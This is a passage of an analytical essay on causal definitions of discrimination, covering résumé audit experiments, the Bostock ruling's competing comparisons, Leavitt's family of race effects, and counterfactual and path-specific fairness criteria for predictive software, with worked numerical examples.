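A coarse model has only one callback rate for Black applicants, which cannot match 10%, 7% and 6% at once, so the alignment is not causally consistent. Mossé and colleagues admit that exact consistency is demanding and allow researchers to relax it. An alignment is approximately consistent if, for every intervention, the distance between the two sides of the equation is smaller than a chosen number ε. For a yes-or-no outcome, one natural measure of distance is the difference in probability. The best single rate here is 8%, which is within 2 points of all three rates, so the alignment passes if ε is 0.03 and fails if ε is 0.01. With a rate of 8%, the coarse model gives race an effect of −4 points, although the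 true effect ranges from −2 to −6 points.

Researchers must also decide how to combine the different effects into one. In the table, the average loss is 4.3 points, the geometric mean is 3.9 and the largest loss is 6. Mossé and colleagues note that an average can hide the people who suffer most, a concern they draw from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on discrimination against Black women. They concede that choosing how to combine effects and how much inconsistency to tolerate requires moral judgement as well as evidence.

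Their account of résumé experiments depends heavily on consistency. Many different people could have the same résumé, so they assign each résumé the gender most common among those people. Let G1 and G2 be the genders that go with résumés R1 and R2. If the alignments are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(G1)) − P(callback | do(G2)) = P(callback | do(R1)) − P(callback | do(R2))

The condition is that the gap between the résumés equals the effect of gender. Mossé and colleagues call it an open question whether changing gender only through what appears on a résumé meets this condition.

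For race, exact consistency is almost certain to fail. If Greg from Harvard had the ancestry, appearance and upbringing of a Black man but the same name and degree, his race would be different on most theories, yet an employer who saw only his résumé would treat him the same. Changing his name to Jamal, however, does affect the callback. Race therefore has no single effect on callbacks, and a résumé experiment measures the effect of making race visible in a particular way, much as a surgical trial measures the effect of surgery by the surgeons who took part.

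Mossé and colleagues also concede that matching résumés may fit very different proportions of each group. For example, a résumé with an engineering degree might fit 8% of men named Andrew but only 2% of women named Anne. The experiment would then compare a fairly common kind of man with a rare kind of woman, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such comparisons strange. Mossé and colleagues answer that an unusual comparison can still be the right one. Someone who believes that female engineers deserve the same opportunities as male engineers has good reason to compare them, even if female engineers are rare. But that belief is a moral premise, so the two sides agree on this point. A single comparison of people who deserve equal treatment may be enough to reveal discrimination. To conclude that there is none, a researcher has to assume that no other relevant comparison, such as one between graduates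 of the universities that Black and white applicants typically attend, would show a difference.

It is not yet known whether race is approximately consistent in real data. Mossé and colleagues say that social scientists are using their framework to test this, but they report no results, and they cite Tolbert's doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment allows a rough check on names alone. If employers responded only to the race a name suggests, the nine Black women's names in the experiment should have had about the same callback rate. With around 200 résumés per name and a true rate of 6.5%, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so Aisha's rate of 2.2% is roughly 2.5 standard errors below the true rate. Chance would produce a gap that large for at least one of nine names about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that the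 names differed in their effects. A better test would randomise names and universities together on many thousands of résumés. Even if race proved approximately consistent in that test, the result would apply only to callbacks, because a category that has a uniform effect on employers may have very uneven effects on health or the risk of arrest.

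## What to hold fixed when comparing people of different races or genders

Anyone who compares a man with a woman to find out whether sex made a difference has to decide what else the two should have in common. The US Supreme Court justices disagreed about this in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) and reached opposite answers. Gerald Bostock had worked for the county for a decade as a child welfare advocate when he joined a gay softball league. The county fired him soon afterwards, and he sued. Title VII forbids employers to fire someone "because of" that person's sex, and the Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay does that.

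### One policy, two comparisons

Neil Gorsuch, writing for a majority of six, held that the law asks judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and whom their employer regards as otherwise identical. If the employer fires the man for this attraction and keeps the woman, the man's sex made the difference.

Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that this comparison "loads the dice". To an employer who doesn't want gay staff, the two employees differ in a second way, because only the man is attracted to his own sex. Alito added two more employees to the example:

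| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | fired | kept |
| Woman | kept | fired |

Gorsuch compares the gay man with a woman who is also attracted to men, whom the employer keeps. Alito compares him with a lesbian, whom the employer also fires. They agree about whom the employer keeps and fires, and disagree only about which woman is the right comparison.

Let s be a person's sex, let a be the sex that person is attracted to, and let o be 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they differ. The employer's policy is then "fire if s = a", or equivalently "fire if o = 1". Changing s while holding a fixed changes the outcome, but changing s while holding o fixed does not. Any two of these variables determine the third, as with HDL, LDL and total cholesterol, so changing a person's sex also changes one of the other two. The instruction to change one thing at a time doesn't specify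 which one.

A rule that separates showers by sex raises the same difficulty. Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, take the example from the employers' side of the oral argument. A man who breaks the rule by using the women's showers fares worse than a woman who uses them, but no worse than a woman who uses the men's showers.

Dembroff and colleagues think such disputes arise because a person's sex affects what their other traits mean to people. A man attracted to men defies a social expectation, while a woman attracted to men meets one. They conclude that social expectations, not the man's bodily features, explain the firing. Mossé and colleagues reply that a causal model can include both explanations. One can ask what would have happened if this employee had been a woman, and what would have happened if nobody had expected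 men to be attracted to women.

### What a court has to decide first

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, argue that a causal test cannot define discrimination. The test gives no answer until someone chooses a comparison, and choosing one requires a view of how an employer should have behaved.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann contrast *Bostock* with accident law. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles per hour in a 25 zone hits a child. He would still have hit the child at 70, but at 25 he could have stopped. Courts use the second comparison because the driver had a duty to drive at 25. In *Bostock*, the justices imagined changing the victim's sex rather than replacing wrongful conduct with proper conduct, so they could not use a duty to choose the comparison. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann would have a court first decide whether a policy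 is discriminatory, perhaps by asking whether it reinforces stereotypes or the subordination of women, and only then ask whether the policy caused the employee's loss.

They are right that the causal facts do not settle the case, since both sides accept the whole table. But the majority also had precedents. In a 1971 case, a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with young children. The Court treated this as sex discrimination, which meant comparing mothers with fathers. Having young children and being attracted to men can each be described without referring to the person's own sex, but same-sex attraction cannot. A court could therefore hold fixed only the traits it can describe without referring to the person's own sex. This approach supports Gorsuch's comparison. It also makes the shower rule a difference in treatment, so the court would need a further reason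 to allow separate showers.

Such a rule still needs a legal or moral defence, and so does Alito's choice. Several lower courts have held that firing someone for having a spouse of another race is race discrimination. Yet an employer who fired everyone in a mixed marriage would pass a test that changed the employee's race and held "married to someone of another race" fixed. Alito answered that history explains why this is race discrimination. His answer is reasonable, but it supports Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, because he uses history rather than the causal test to choose the comparison.

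### A family of effects

Leavitt gives a general treatment of these choices. The unit is one decision-maker making one decision, such as a recruiter reading one résumé. Let z be the race on the résumé, with 1 for Black and 0 for white, and let v stand for its other traits. The recruiter's response would be y(z, v). An effect of race is any difference of the form

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

The two résumés must differ in race, but their other traits may be the same (v = v′) or different. To average these comparisons into a single effect, a researcher has to choose which pairs to compare and how to weight them. Below, ȳ(z, v) is the average response of all the recruiters to a résumé with race z and traits v.

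The all-else-equal effect compares résumés whose other traits are the same:

Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v)

For each set of traits v, the formula multiplies the difference between the responses to Black and white applicants by a weight, ρ(v), that is the same for both races. It then adds up the results.

The within-race effect lets the other traits differ as they do between the two groups:

Σ ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) q₀(v)

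Here q₁(v) is the proportion of Black applicants with traits v, and q₀(v) is the proportion of white applicants with those traits. The formula averages the responses for each race separately and then subtracts one average from the other.

In this invented example, the only other trait is the applicant's school:

| | Callback rate, white applicants | Callback rate, Black applicants | Share of white applicants | Share of Black applicants |
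|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 80% | 40% |
| School B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 20% | 60% |

Among applicants from the same school, Black applicants have a callback rate 2 percentage points lower than white applicants, so the all-else-equal effect is −0.02. The within-race effect compares average rates across both schools, which are (0.4 × 0.28) + (0.6 × 0.13) = 0.19 for Black applicants and (0.8 × 0.30) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.27 for white applicants. This effect is −0.08, four times as large. The other 6 points come from how recruiters respond to the schools. Black applicants are 40 percentage points more likely to have attended school B, which lowers an applicant's callback rate by 15 points, so the difference in schools adds 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the gap.

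The gap here is the same at both schools, so the all-else-equal effect doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose instead that recruiters treated Black graduates of school A 4 points worse and ignored race among graduates of school B. The all-else-equal effect would then be −3.2 points if the researcher weighted the schools by the share of white applicants who attended each, and −1.6 points if she used the shares for Black applicants.

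Sometimes no single set of weights represents both groups well. In an example with invented figures, Leavitt supposes that 60% of Black arrestees both come from a disadvantaged neighbourhood and have a long criminal record, while 5% have neither trait. Among white arrestees, 5% have both traits and 60% have neither. The remaining 35% of each group have exactly one. A researcher could compare only people with exactly one trait, but she would leave out 65% of each group. If she includes everyone, an all-else-equal comparison has to give weight to people who are rare in one of the groups, such as white arrestees with both traits.

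### Holding some things fixed

Mixed effects hold some traits fixed, here called f, and let the remaining traits, r, vary by race:

Σ ρ(f) [Σ ȳ(1, f, r) q₁(r | f) − Σ ȳ(0, f, r) q₀(r | f)]

The formula calculates a within-race effect among people with each value of f, then averages these effects using the same weights for both races. Leavitt's example is police use of force. Openly carrying a weapon may justify force, so a researcher might hold it fixed. Dress and neighbourhood do not justify force, so she might let them differ between Black and white civilians as they do in life.

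Suppose the résumés in the school example also list grades. The callback rates above are for applicants with good grades, and poor grades lower every rate by 10 points. Good grades belong to 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and within each race grades are unrelated to school. The researcher can now report four effects of race:

| Traits held fixed | Effect on callback rate |
|---|---|
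| School and grades | −2 points |
| School | −3 points |
| Grades | −8 points |
| Neither | −9 points |

A researcher who lets other traits vary with race also has to decide which population's racial gaps to use. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if we adjust for that school's gap between Black and white pupils, or a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby if we use the national gap. The essay argues that "causal facts" cannot determine which Greg is the right comparison, since each gap is equally real.

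Published statistics may not be enough even after a researcher has chosen a population. If 60% of Black applicants attended school B and 50% have good grades, the share with both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Leavitt points out that researchers need data on how traits combine within each race, or have to make assumptions about how they combine.

### What randomisation has to achieve

Researchers often defend the all-else-equal comparison as a requirement of a sound experiment. Leavitt argues that this confuses randomly assigning résumés to recruiters with making race unrelated to the other traits on the résumés. Only the random assignment is needed for an unbiased estimate.

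For example, a researcher could put Black names on three-quarters of the résumés from school B and only a quarter of those from school A. If she sends the résumés to recruiters at random, the average response to each combination of race and school is still unbiased, and she can combine the four averages using the weights she has chosen. But if she sent most résumés with Black names to recruiters who rarely call anyone back, she would confuse the effect of race with differences between recruiters. Leavitt would use the word "confounding" only for this second problem.

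The researcher needs responses to every combination that has any weight. An experiment has an advantage here over records of real applicants, because she can invent résumés that are rare or missing in those records.

Many researchers accept whatever weights their design produces. In conjoint experiments, people judge profiles made up of randomly chosen traits. Leavitt cites a review which found that 88% of articles using this method gave every value of every trait the same probability. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their probabilities in the main text. A study that uses equal probabilities would treat schools A and B as equally common, regardless of how many real applicants attended each.

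### Hispanic candidates who campaign in Spanish

Leavitt applies the two extreme effects to an experiment by Marques Zárate, Enrique Quezada-Llanes and Angel Armenta (2024). Hispanic adults from across the United States read about a fictional politician, either Josh Martin, "who is White", or Josué Martínez, "who is Latino". They then heard a recorded speech that was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Respondents rated the politician on a 0-to-1 scale that combined trust, liking, feeling represented and willingness to vote for him.

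Leavitt based the weights on candidates for the US House of Representatives who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Of these candidates, 49 were Anglo and 77 were Hispanic. The table gives the average ratings from the experiment and, in brackets, the proportion of real candidates who used each accent.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo candidate | 0.49 (96%) | 0.63 (4%) |
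| Hispanic candidate | 0.49 (17%) | 0.62 (83%) |

The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03. The within-race effect is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates on the within-race measure but not on the all-else-equal measure.

A native accent raised either candidate's rating by about 0.13, and Hispanic politicians are far more likely to have one. An Anglo politician with a native accent did just as well as a Hispanic one. Describing the result as a preference for Hispanic candidates is therefore misleading without adding that accent accounts for all of it. Someone who considers accent part of being Hispanic can still call it an effect of ethnicity, but an Anglo candidate deciding whether to take Spanish lessons needs to know about the accent. The confidence intervals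 ignore the uncertainty in the campaign proportions, which come from only 126 politicians.

### When a researcher controls only a cue

So far, the researcher has been able to set both the race and the other traits on a file. If she controls only a name or photograph, the reader's own reactions determine which other perceptions change along with race. Leavitt writes z(w) and v(w) for the race and other traits that a person would perceive after seeing cue w. The effect of the cue on that person is

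y(z(1), v(1)) − y(z(0), v(0))

The cue's effect is an effect of perceived race among people whose perception of race it would change. It is an all-else-equal effect for those whose other perceptions would stay the same, and a mixed or within-race effect for the rest. The researcher can estimate the average effect over all these people, but she can't choose how much each kind of effect contributes to it.

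To do so, she divides the cue's average effect on decisions by its average effect on perceived race. This is how a 3.2-point gap in callbacks became an effect of 4 points when only 80% of employers noticed what a name implied. The method assumes that the cue doesn't shift anyone's perception of race in the opposite direction from the one intended, and that it affects decisions only through what people perceive. It also assumes that if the cue doesn't change someone's perception of race, it doesn't change their other perceptions either. Suppose the name lowers callbacks by 3 points among the 80%, and by 1 point among the other 20%, who miss its racial meaning but think the applicant is poor. The average effect is 2.6 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 3.25 points instead of 3.

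Zárate and co-authors asked respondents which race they thought the candidate was, so Leavitt could estimate the effect of seeing him as Hispanic. With the English speech, the Hispanic name and label raised the proportion who saw the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points. Among the people whose perception changed, seeing him as Hispanic raised his rating by 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. With either Spanish speech, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Accent also affected perceived race. After the Spanish speech with a native accent, 35% thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic, compared with 8% after the English speech.

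Leavitt's all-else-equal effect of roughly zero covers only the Spanish speeches. When both candidates spoke English, which also holds language fixed, the name and label seem to have raised ratings by about 0.12 (0.14 × 0.86). If the three speeches had equal weight, the all-else-equal effect would be about 0.04. Whether Hispanic voters appear to favour Hispanic candidates therefore depends on whether the researcher holds language fixed and, if so, which language she chooses.

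The 0.14 estimate may include more than the effect of ethnicity if the name Josué directly conveyed other traits. In a separate survey, people rated the name as much more foreign than typical white names, slightly more working-class and less Republican.

### Reasons for choosing a comparison

What to hold fixed depends partly on which traits one thinks make up the category. A study of discrimination in France sent employers applications from fictitious women of Senegalese origin, some Muslim and some Christian, and fewer employers responded to the Muslims. This comparison isolates religion from national origin. But the French public debate, as Leavitt describes it, is mainly about Muslims of North African origin, many of whom speak Arabic, and Christians of European origin. A researcher who thinks being Muslim is only a matter of religion should prefer the study's comparison, while one who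 thinks the French category "Muslim" includes origin and language should let these traits vary too.

Whatever her theory of the category, a researcher may have other reasons to hold part of it fixed, such as wanting to know how race affects a decision. Daniel Butler and David Broockman sent US state legislators requests for help under racially distinctive names. Legislators might favour their own party's supporters and guess a person's party from their race, so some requests stated the sender's party. If stating it removes a racial gap, guesses about party probably caused the gap. If some of the gap remains, race produces the rest in some other way, but that remainder is no more an effect of race than the part that disappeared.

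Researchers can also hold fixed traits they think justify different treatment. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined health-care disparities in 2002 as racial differences in the quality of care that are not due to "access-related factors" or to "clinical needs, preferences, and appropriateness of intervention". Thomas McGuire and co-authors applied the definition by holding patients' health fixed and letting income and education differ by race.

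An invented example shows how much the choice of what to hold fixed can matter. Healthy patients with enough money visit a clinic twice a year on average. Illness adds three visits and poverty removes two. Among white patients, 20% are ill and 20% are poor, while among Black patients, 40% are ill and 50% are poor. Within each race, illness and poverty are unrelated. Race makes no difference among patients with the same health and income, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. The raw gap is also zero, because both groups average 2.2 visits. But if we hold health fixed and let poverty vary by race, Black patients make 0.6 fewer visits than white patients. On McGuire's approach this is a disparity, because poverty doesn't reduce the need for care.

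The definition also allows a different result, because "access-related factors" could include being unable to afford a visit. Researchers should then hold income fixed too, and they would find no disparity. They have to decide whether the health system is responsible for differences in care that are due to poverty.

### Legitimate differences

If we treat the within-race effect as discrimination, we seem to blame people for responding to things that have nothing to do with race. Suppose recruiters never look at names and call back 30% of applicants from school A and 15% from school B. With the same shares of applicants as before, the average callback rate is 21% for Black applicants and 27% for white applicants. The within-race effect is −6 percentage points, although changing only the race on a résumé would never change a recruiter's decision. If school A teaches skills that the job requires,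 it seems wrong to call this gap discrimination.

A researcher using Leavitt's framework can respond by holding legitimate traits fixed and letting only the others vary. If school is a legitimate reason, the effect in this example becomes zero. If school matters to recruiters only as a sign of social class, the researcher may let it vary and report the 6 points.

This answers the objection to the whole family of effects, but on this account a within-race effect does not by itself measure discrimination, because it is the combined effect of changing an applicant's race and changing other traits in the proportions found in each group. American law also distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone differently because of race, from disparate impact, in which a rule that ignores race does more harm to one group.

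Sorting traits into legitimate and illegitimate ones may still be too crude, because recruiters can give a relevant trait too much weight. Suppose the better training at school A would justify a 5-point difference in callback rates, but recruiters create a 15-point difference. Holding school fixed hides the excess weight, and letting it vary counts the justified part as well. A researcher who could test applicants' skills might hold those fixed instead. With the shares in the example, 2 of the 6 points would then be justified (0.40 × 5) and 4 would not. If recruiters undervalue school B because they think of it as a Black school, race helps to explain those 4 points, and the same prejudice harms the school's white graduates.

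## What causal definitions of algorithmic fairness assume about race and gender

Developers who want software to treat people fairly must choose a comparison and write it as a formula before the software makes any decisions. Several well-known formulas contain an intervention on race or gender. Two developers who understand that intervention differently can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions about whether the same software is fair.

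### Infer, change, recompute

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be her protected attribute, X the other things on her record, and U the background factors that nobody recorded. Ŷ is the prediction, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction she would get if her attribute were a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every actual attribute a, every alternative a′ and every possible prediction y,

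P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, since both take her actual record and attribute as known. A developer who has a structural causal model can calculate the right-hand side in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors U from her record and attribute.
2. Replace the equation for A with the new value a′.
3. Recompute everything that A affects, including her record, and then the prediction.

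Only things that A does not affect stay fixed, so her school and work history may change. The first step uses traits that came after race as evidence about the hidden background factors. Adjusting for such traits can distort an estimate, but *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) explains why using them as evidence is different.

A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's race were changed. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because opposite effects can cancel out, as they did between the companies that favoured men and those that favoured women.

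Deleting the race field is not enough either. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who ignores race and charges owners of red cars more will overcharge this group. An insurer who knows a driver's race can account for the group's taste in cars and estimate aggression more accurately.

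The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to base predictions only on variables that the attribute does not affect. Taken literally, this rule allows a developer to use the race of an applicant's mother, which affects the applicant's race but is not affected by it. Kusner and colleagues would normally add the mother's race to the list of protected attributes.

### One rule, four changes

Suppose a college accepts applicants who score at least 57. The software does not read the field that records an applicant's group, but the groups differ in schooling and other things that affect the score. With invented numbers,

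score = 60 − 10A + U

An applicant with A = 1 scores 52, so her U must be 2. Her group loses 10 points, 6 because of poorly funded schools and 4 because of less private tutoring. Someone who wants to know how she would have scored in the other group could make any of four changes.

| What changes | Her score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The group field on her form | 52 | reject |
| A, in the causal model | 62 | accept |
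| School funding only | 58 | accept |
| Tutoring only | 56 | reject |

Counterfactual fairness uses the second change, and by that standard the rule is unfair to her. A developer could fix it by giving everyone with A = 1 another 10 points, so that the adjusted score depends only on U. But a developer who doesn't think race affects tutoring would draw no arrow between them and would add only 6 points. Each developer could say that their software is counterfactually fair according to their own model.

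Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores, and assumed that race and sex affect all three. One fair predictor used an unobserved variable called knowledge, which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. Another subtracted the average effects of race and sex from undergraduate grades and exam scores, then made predictions from what was left. The table shows each method's root-mean-square error, a measure of how far its predictions typically were from the actual grades.

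| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| All the data, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Average effects of race and sex subtracted | 0.918 |
| Knowledge only | 0.929 |

Fairness in this sense slightly reduced accuracy. To check whether the first two methods were unfair, Kusner and colleagues changed students' race in data generated from their fitted model, and the predictions shifted. This shows what the methods would do if the model were right. If worse schools leave Black students knowing less, knowledge in the ordinary sense depends on race, so for the model's knowledge variable to be independent of race, it has to mean something like what a student would have known after equal schooling.

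### Fair and unfair routes

A developer may think that some effects of race or gender on a prediction are acceptable. Path-specific fairness requires only that the prediction stay the same when the attribute changes along the causal paths the developer considers unfair, while keeping its actual value along the others.

The Berkeley admissions data are the usual example, because sex could affect admission either directly or through an applicant's choice of department. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) points out that comparing overall admission rates includes both effects, while comparing rates within departments includes only the direct one.

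Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let M(a) be the department an applicant would choose with sex a, and let Y be 1 for admission. The two effects are

direct: P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, M(0)) = 1)

indirect: P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, M(0)) = 1)

The real university had many departments, but two are enough to show the calculation with invented figures.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Share of men applying | Share of women applying |
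|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 60% | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| Department 2 | 20% | 22% | 30% | 70% |

The university admits 48% of the men and 34% of the women. If women chose departments as men do, it would admit (0.7 × 62) + (0.3 × 22) = 50% of them, so the direct effect is 2 points in women's favour. If men chose departments as women do, it would admit 32% of them, so the indirect effect is −16 points. The two effects add up to the 14-point gap. The calculation assumes that choice of department and admission have no common causes, so it would be wrong if, for example, better-qualified applicants tended to choose the second department.

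Whether the 16 points count as unfair depends on why women choose the second department. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a "resolving variable" as one that the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If department is a resolving variable, the university has not discriminated against women. If schools steered girls away from the subjects taught in the first department, a critic might not accept department as a resolving variable. Binkyte and colleagues similarly distinguish "explaining" variables, such as a job applicant's record of community service, from "proxy" variables, such as a home address. All these methods also assume that sex and choice of department are separate variables, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

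Sometimes a protected attribute affects one variable both in ways the developer accepts and in ways the developer does not. Suppose a supervisor's rating of an employee is Z = 2X − 3A + V, where X is years of training, A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and V is everything else that affects the rating. The developer accepts differences in training but not the 3-point penalty. A woman with four years of training and a rating of 6 has V = 1, so she would have been rated 9 as a man with the same training. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, suggests building the predictor from the person's actual training and the ratings they would have under each value of the attribute. Her ratings are 6 as a woman and 9 as a man, and a man with the same training and V has the same two ratings.

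### A proxy in place of the attribute

Kilbertus and colleagues think that interventions on race and gender are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize" for individuals. They propose intervening on a proxy instead, such as a name, a visual feature or the language spoken at home. If P is the proxy and R the prediction, the software is free of proxy discrimination when, for any two values p and p′,

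P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The developer may still have to do more than delete the proxy. Let P be 1 if a pupil speaks another language at home, and suppose that this lowers her score on a verbal test:

X = 70 − 3A − 5P + N

N stands for other influences. Software that uses only the test score X gives these pupils a prediction 5 points lower, even though the language they speak is not an input. The developer can cancel this effect by using R = X + 5P. A still takes off 3 points by other routes, which this criterion allows.

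The developer also has to know that the effect is 5 points, and the gap in the raw data may be different. If A is 1 for 80% of the pupils who speak another language at home and for 20% of the others, the average gap between the two groups is 5 + (0.6 × 3) = 6.8 points, and adding 6.8 points would overcorrect.

This approach avoids the question of what a pupil would have been like with another race, but it supports a narrower claim. The college's rule passes a proxy test for names, because the software doesn't read them, even though the applicant lost her place because of group differences in schooling and tutoring. The proxy may also be ambiguous. Speaking English at home might mean having parents who grew up with English, or parents who are still learning it and practise with their children, and the two might affect verbal test scores differently.

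### What the critics and defenders dispute

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactual fairness may commit developers to an indefensible theory of race. They consider how three views of race bear on the claim that Nora, a law school applicant, would have been admitted had she not been Latina. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, the category exists because of a history of domination and is useful for fighting injustice, so they think it arguably cannot vary apart from that purpose. If race is a set of inherited biological traits, a model could change those traits one at a time, but this view is scientifically outdated.

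This argument by elimination leaves out thin constructionism. Under that view, a developer can suppose that society had classified Nora's ancestry differently without relying on a biological theory of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart are more persuasive when they argue that developers have to say which change they mean.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also mistakenly describe the definition as keeping everything about a person the same except her race. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) objects that critics overlook how a causal model lets other traits change along with the attribute. But Kasirzadeh and Smart make a better version of their own point when they ask how developers know which traits do not depend on race. The college's two developers disagreed about this when deciding whether to draw an arrow from race to tutoring.

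Pearl responds to such disagreements by arguing that people experience the same world and share a mental model of its causes. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see society from different positions and form different causal models. They recommend that developers first answer a list of questions, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and whether their choice could harm efforts against racial injustice. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal methods on the ground that they make the assumptions behind ideas of fairness explicit. Both sides want developers to state their assumptions but disagree about whether those assumptions can be good enough.

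Kusner and colleagues had anticipated the objection that nobody can intervene on race. They call it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes, and offer two ways to understand the intervention. One is to treat "race" in a model as shorthand for several specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could make them all at once. In the college example, setting A to 0 would be shorthand for changing both school funding and tutoring. This works if the developer lists the changes. Without a list, setting A to 0 could mean a change worth 6 points or one worth 10. If the college raised its threshold to 60, only the longer list of changes would get the applicant in.

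They also point to experiments that randomise names on job applications, which they treat as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this defence because people do not agree on what race is, and so do not agree on what perceiving it involves. But a recruiter can form a belief about an applicant's race without a theory of race. Weinberger raises a more serious objection, that perceived race cannot replace race in a model that also covers earlier events. The law school model is one of these, since it has arrows from race to undergraduate grades.

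Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, calls one form of the criticism an "old favorite zombie". In this form, critics argue that we cannot talk about any aspect of race as a cause because race has many aspects and no single change obviously controls them all. Silva is right that this doesn't follow, since school funding can be a cause whether or not race as a whole is one. But the college's rule would still treat the applicant differently depending on which aspects the developer changes, and Silva's reply does not help the developer choose them.

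Silva also thinks critics misunderstand what counterfactual fairness is for. Silva sees it as a filter that selects which information in a person's record a prediction may use, not as a test of whether an existing outcome is fair. The college would use the filter to remove the effects of group membership from the score before ranking applicants. But the college would still have to decide what to remove, so treating counterfactual fairness as a filter does not make the intervention any clearer.

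Filtering can also conflict with predicting accurately. Suppose the score of 52 accurately predicts how the applicant will do at college, because her weak schooling will continue to hold her back. Silva acknowledges that admitting her, or lending to a business owner whose customers may be prejudiced, could expose that person to a real risk of failure. Silva suggests sharing the burden, for example by having a government or charity cover part of a lender's losses, a remedy that would help whichever theory of race is right.

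### Letting related traits follow

Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish two ways of changing an attribute. In a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") change, only the attribute changes. In a *mutatis mutandis* ("changing what needs to be changed") change, the traits the attribute affects change too. They use the second in a method for finding discrimination in a set of past decisions.

In an example from Alvarez and Ruggieri, a bank's software rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. They use a causal model in which gender affects both salary and balance. Under this model, she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 if she were a man. Their method compares the rejection rate among women similar to her with the rate among men similar to this hypothetical man. A conventional test would compare her with men who have about the same salary and balance as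 she does.

Comparing groups lets them put a confidence interval on the difference. Suppose the bank rejected 60% of the similar women and 30% of the similar men. With 50 people in each group, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 14 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 in each group, the lower limit is −5 points, and the evidence is too weak to rule out chance. In their experiments, the new method found more cases of possible discrimination than the conventional one.

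This is to be expected when the attribute lowers people's salaries, because the method compares poorer women with richer men. A bank could answer that someone who earns 50,796 finds it easier to repay a loan. Alvarez and Ruggieri are concerned with indirect discrimination under EU law, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage. The bank's answer could justify the practice, but a court would have to decide whether to accept it.

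The confidence interval is calculated as if the salary of 50,796 were exact. If a different causal model gave a salary of 42,000, the method would select a different group of men and might find no gap. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no "ground-truth" model and describe theirs as an agreed view of the problem that experts and the people affected can contribute to.

### Unknown equations and undefined changes

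Even if everyone agrees on what it means to change A, nobody can observe how one person would score in both groups. The college's equation assumes that the applicant's U would be 2 either way. Suppose instead that a person would score 60 + U₀ in one group and 50 + U₁ in the other, where U₀ and U₁ each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. All we know about this applicant is that U₁ = 2. Her chance of acceptance in the other group then depends on the correlation between U₀ and U₁:

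| Correlation | Chance that she would score at least 57 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0 | 73% |

No experiment can reveal the correlation, because even an experimenter who could assign people to groups would see each person in only one group. Silva uses a similar example to refute a claim that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, which requires a prediction to have the same distribution in every group. Adding 10 points for everyone with A = 1 achieves demographic parity whatever the correlation is, but it achieves counterfactual fairness only if the correlation is 1.

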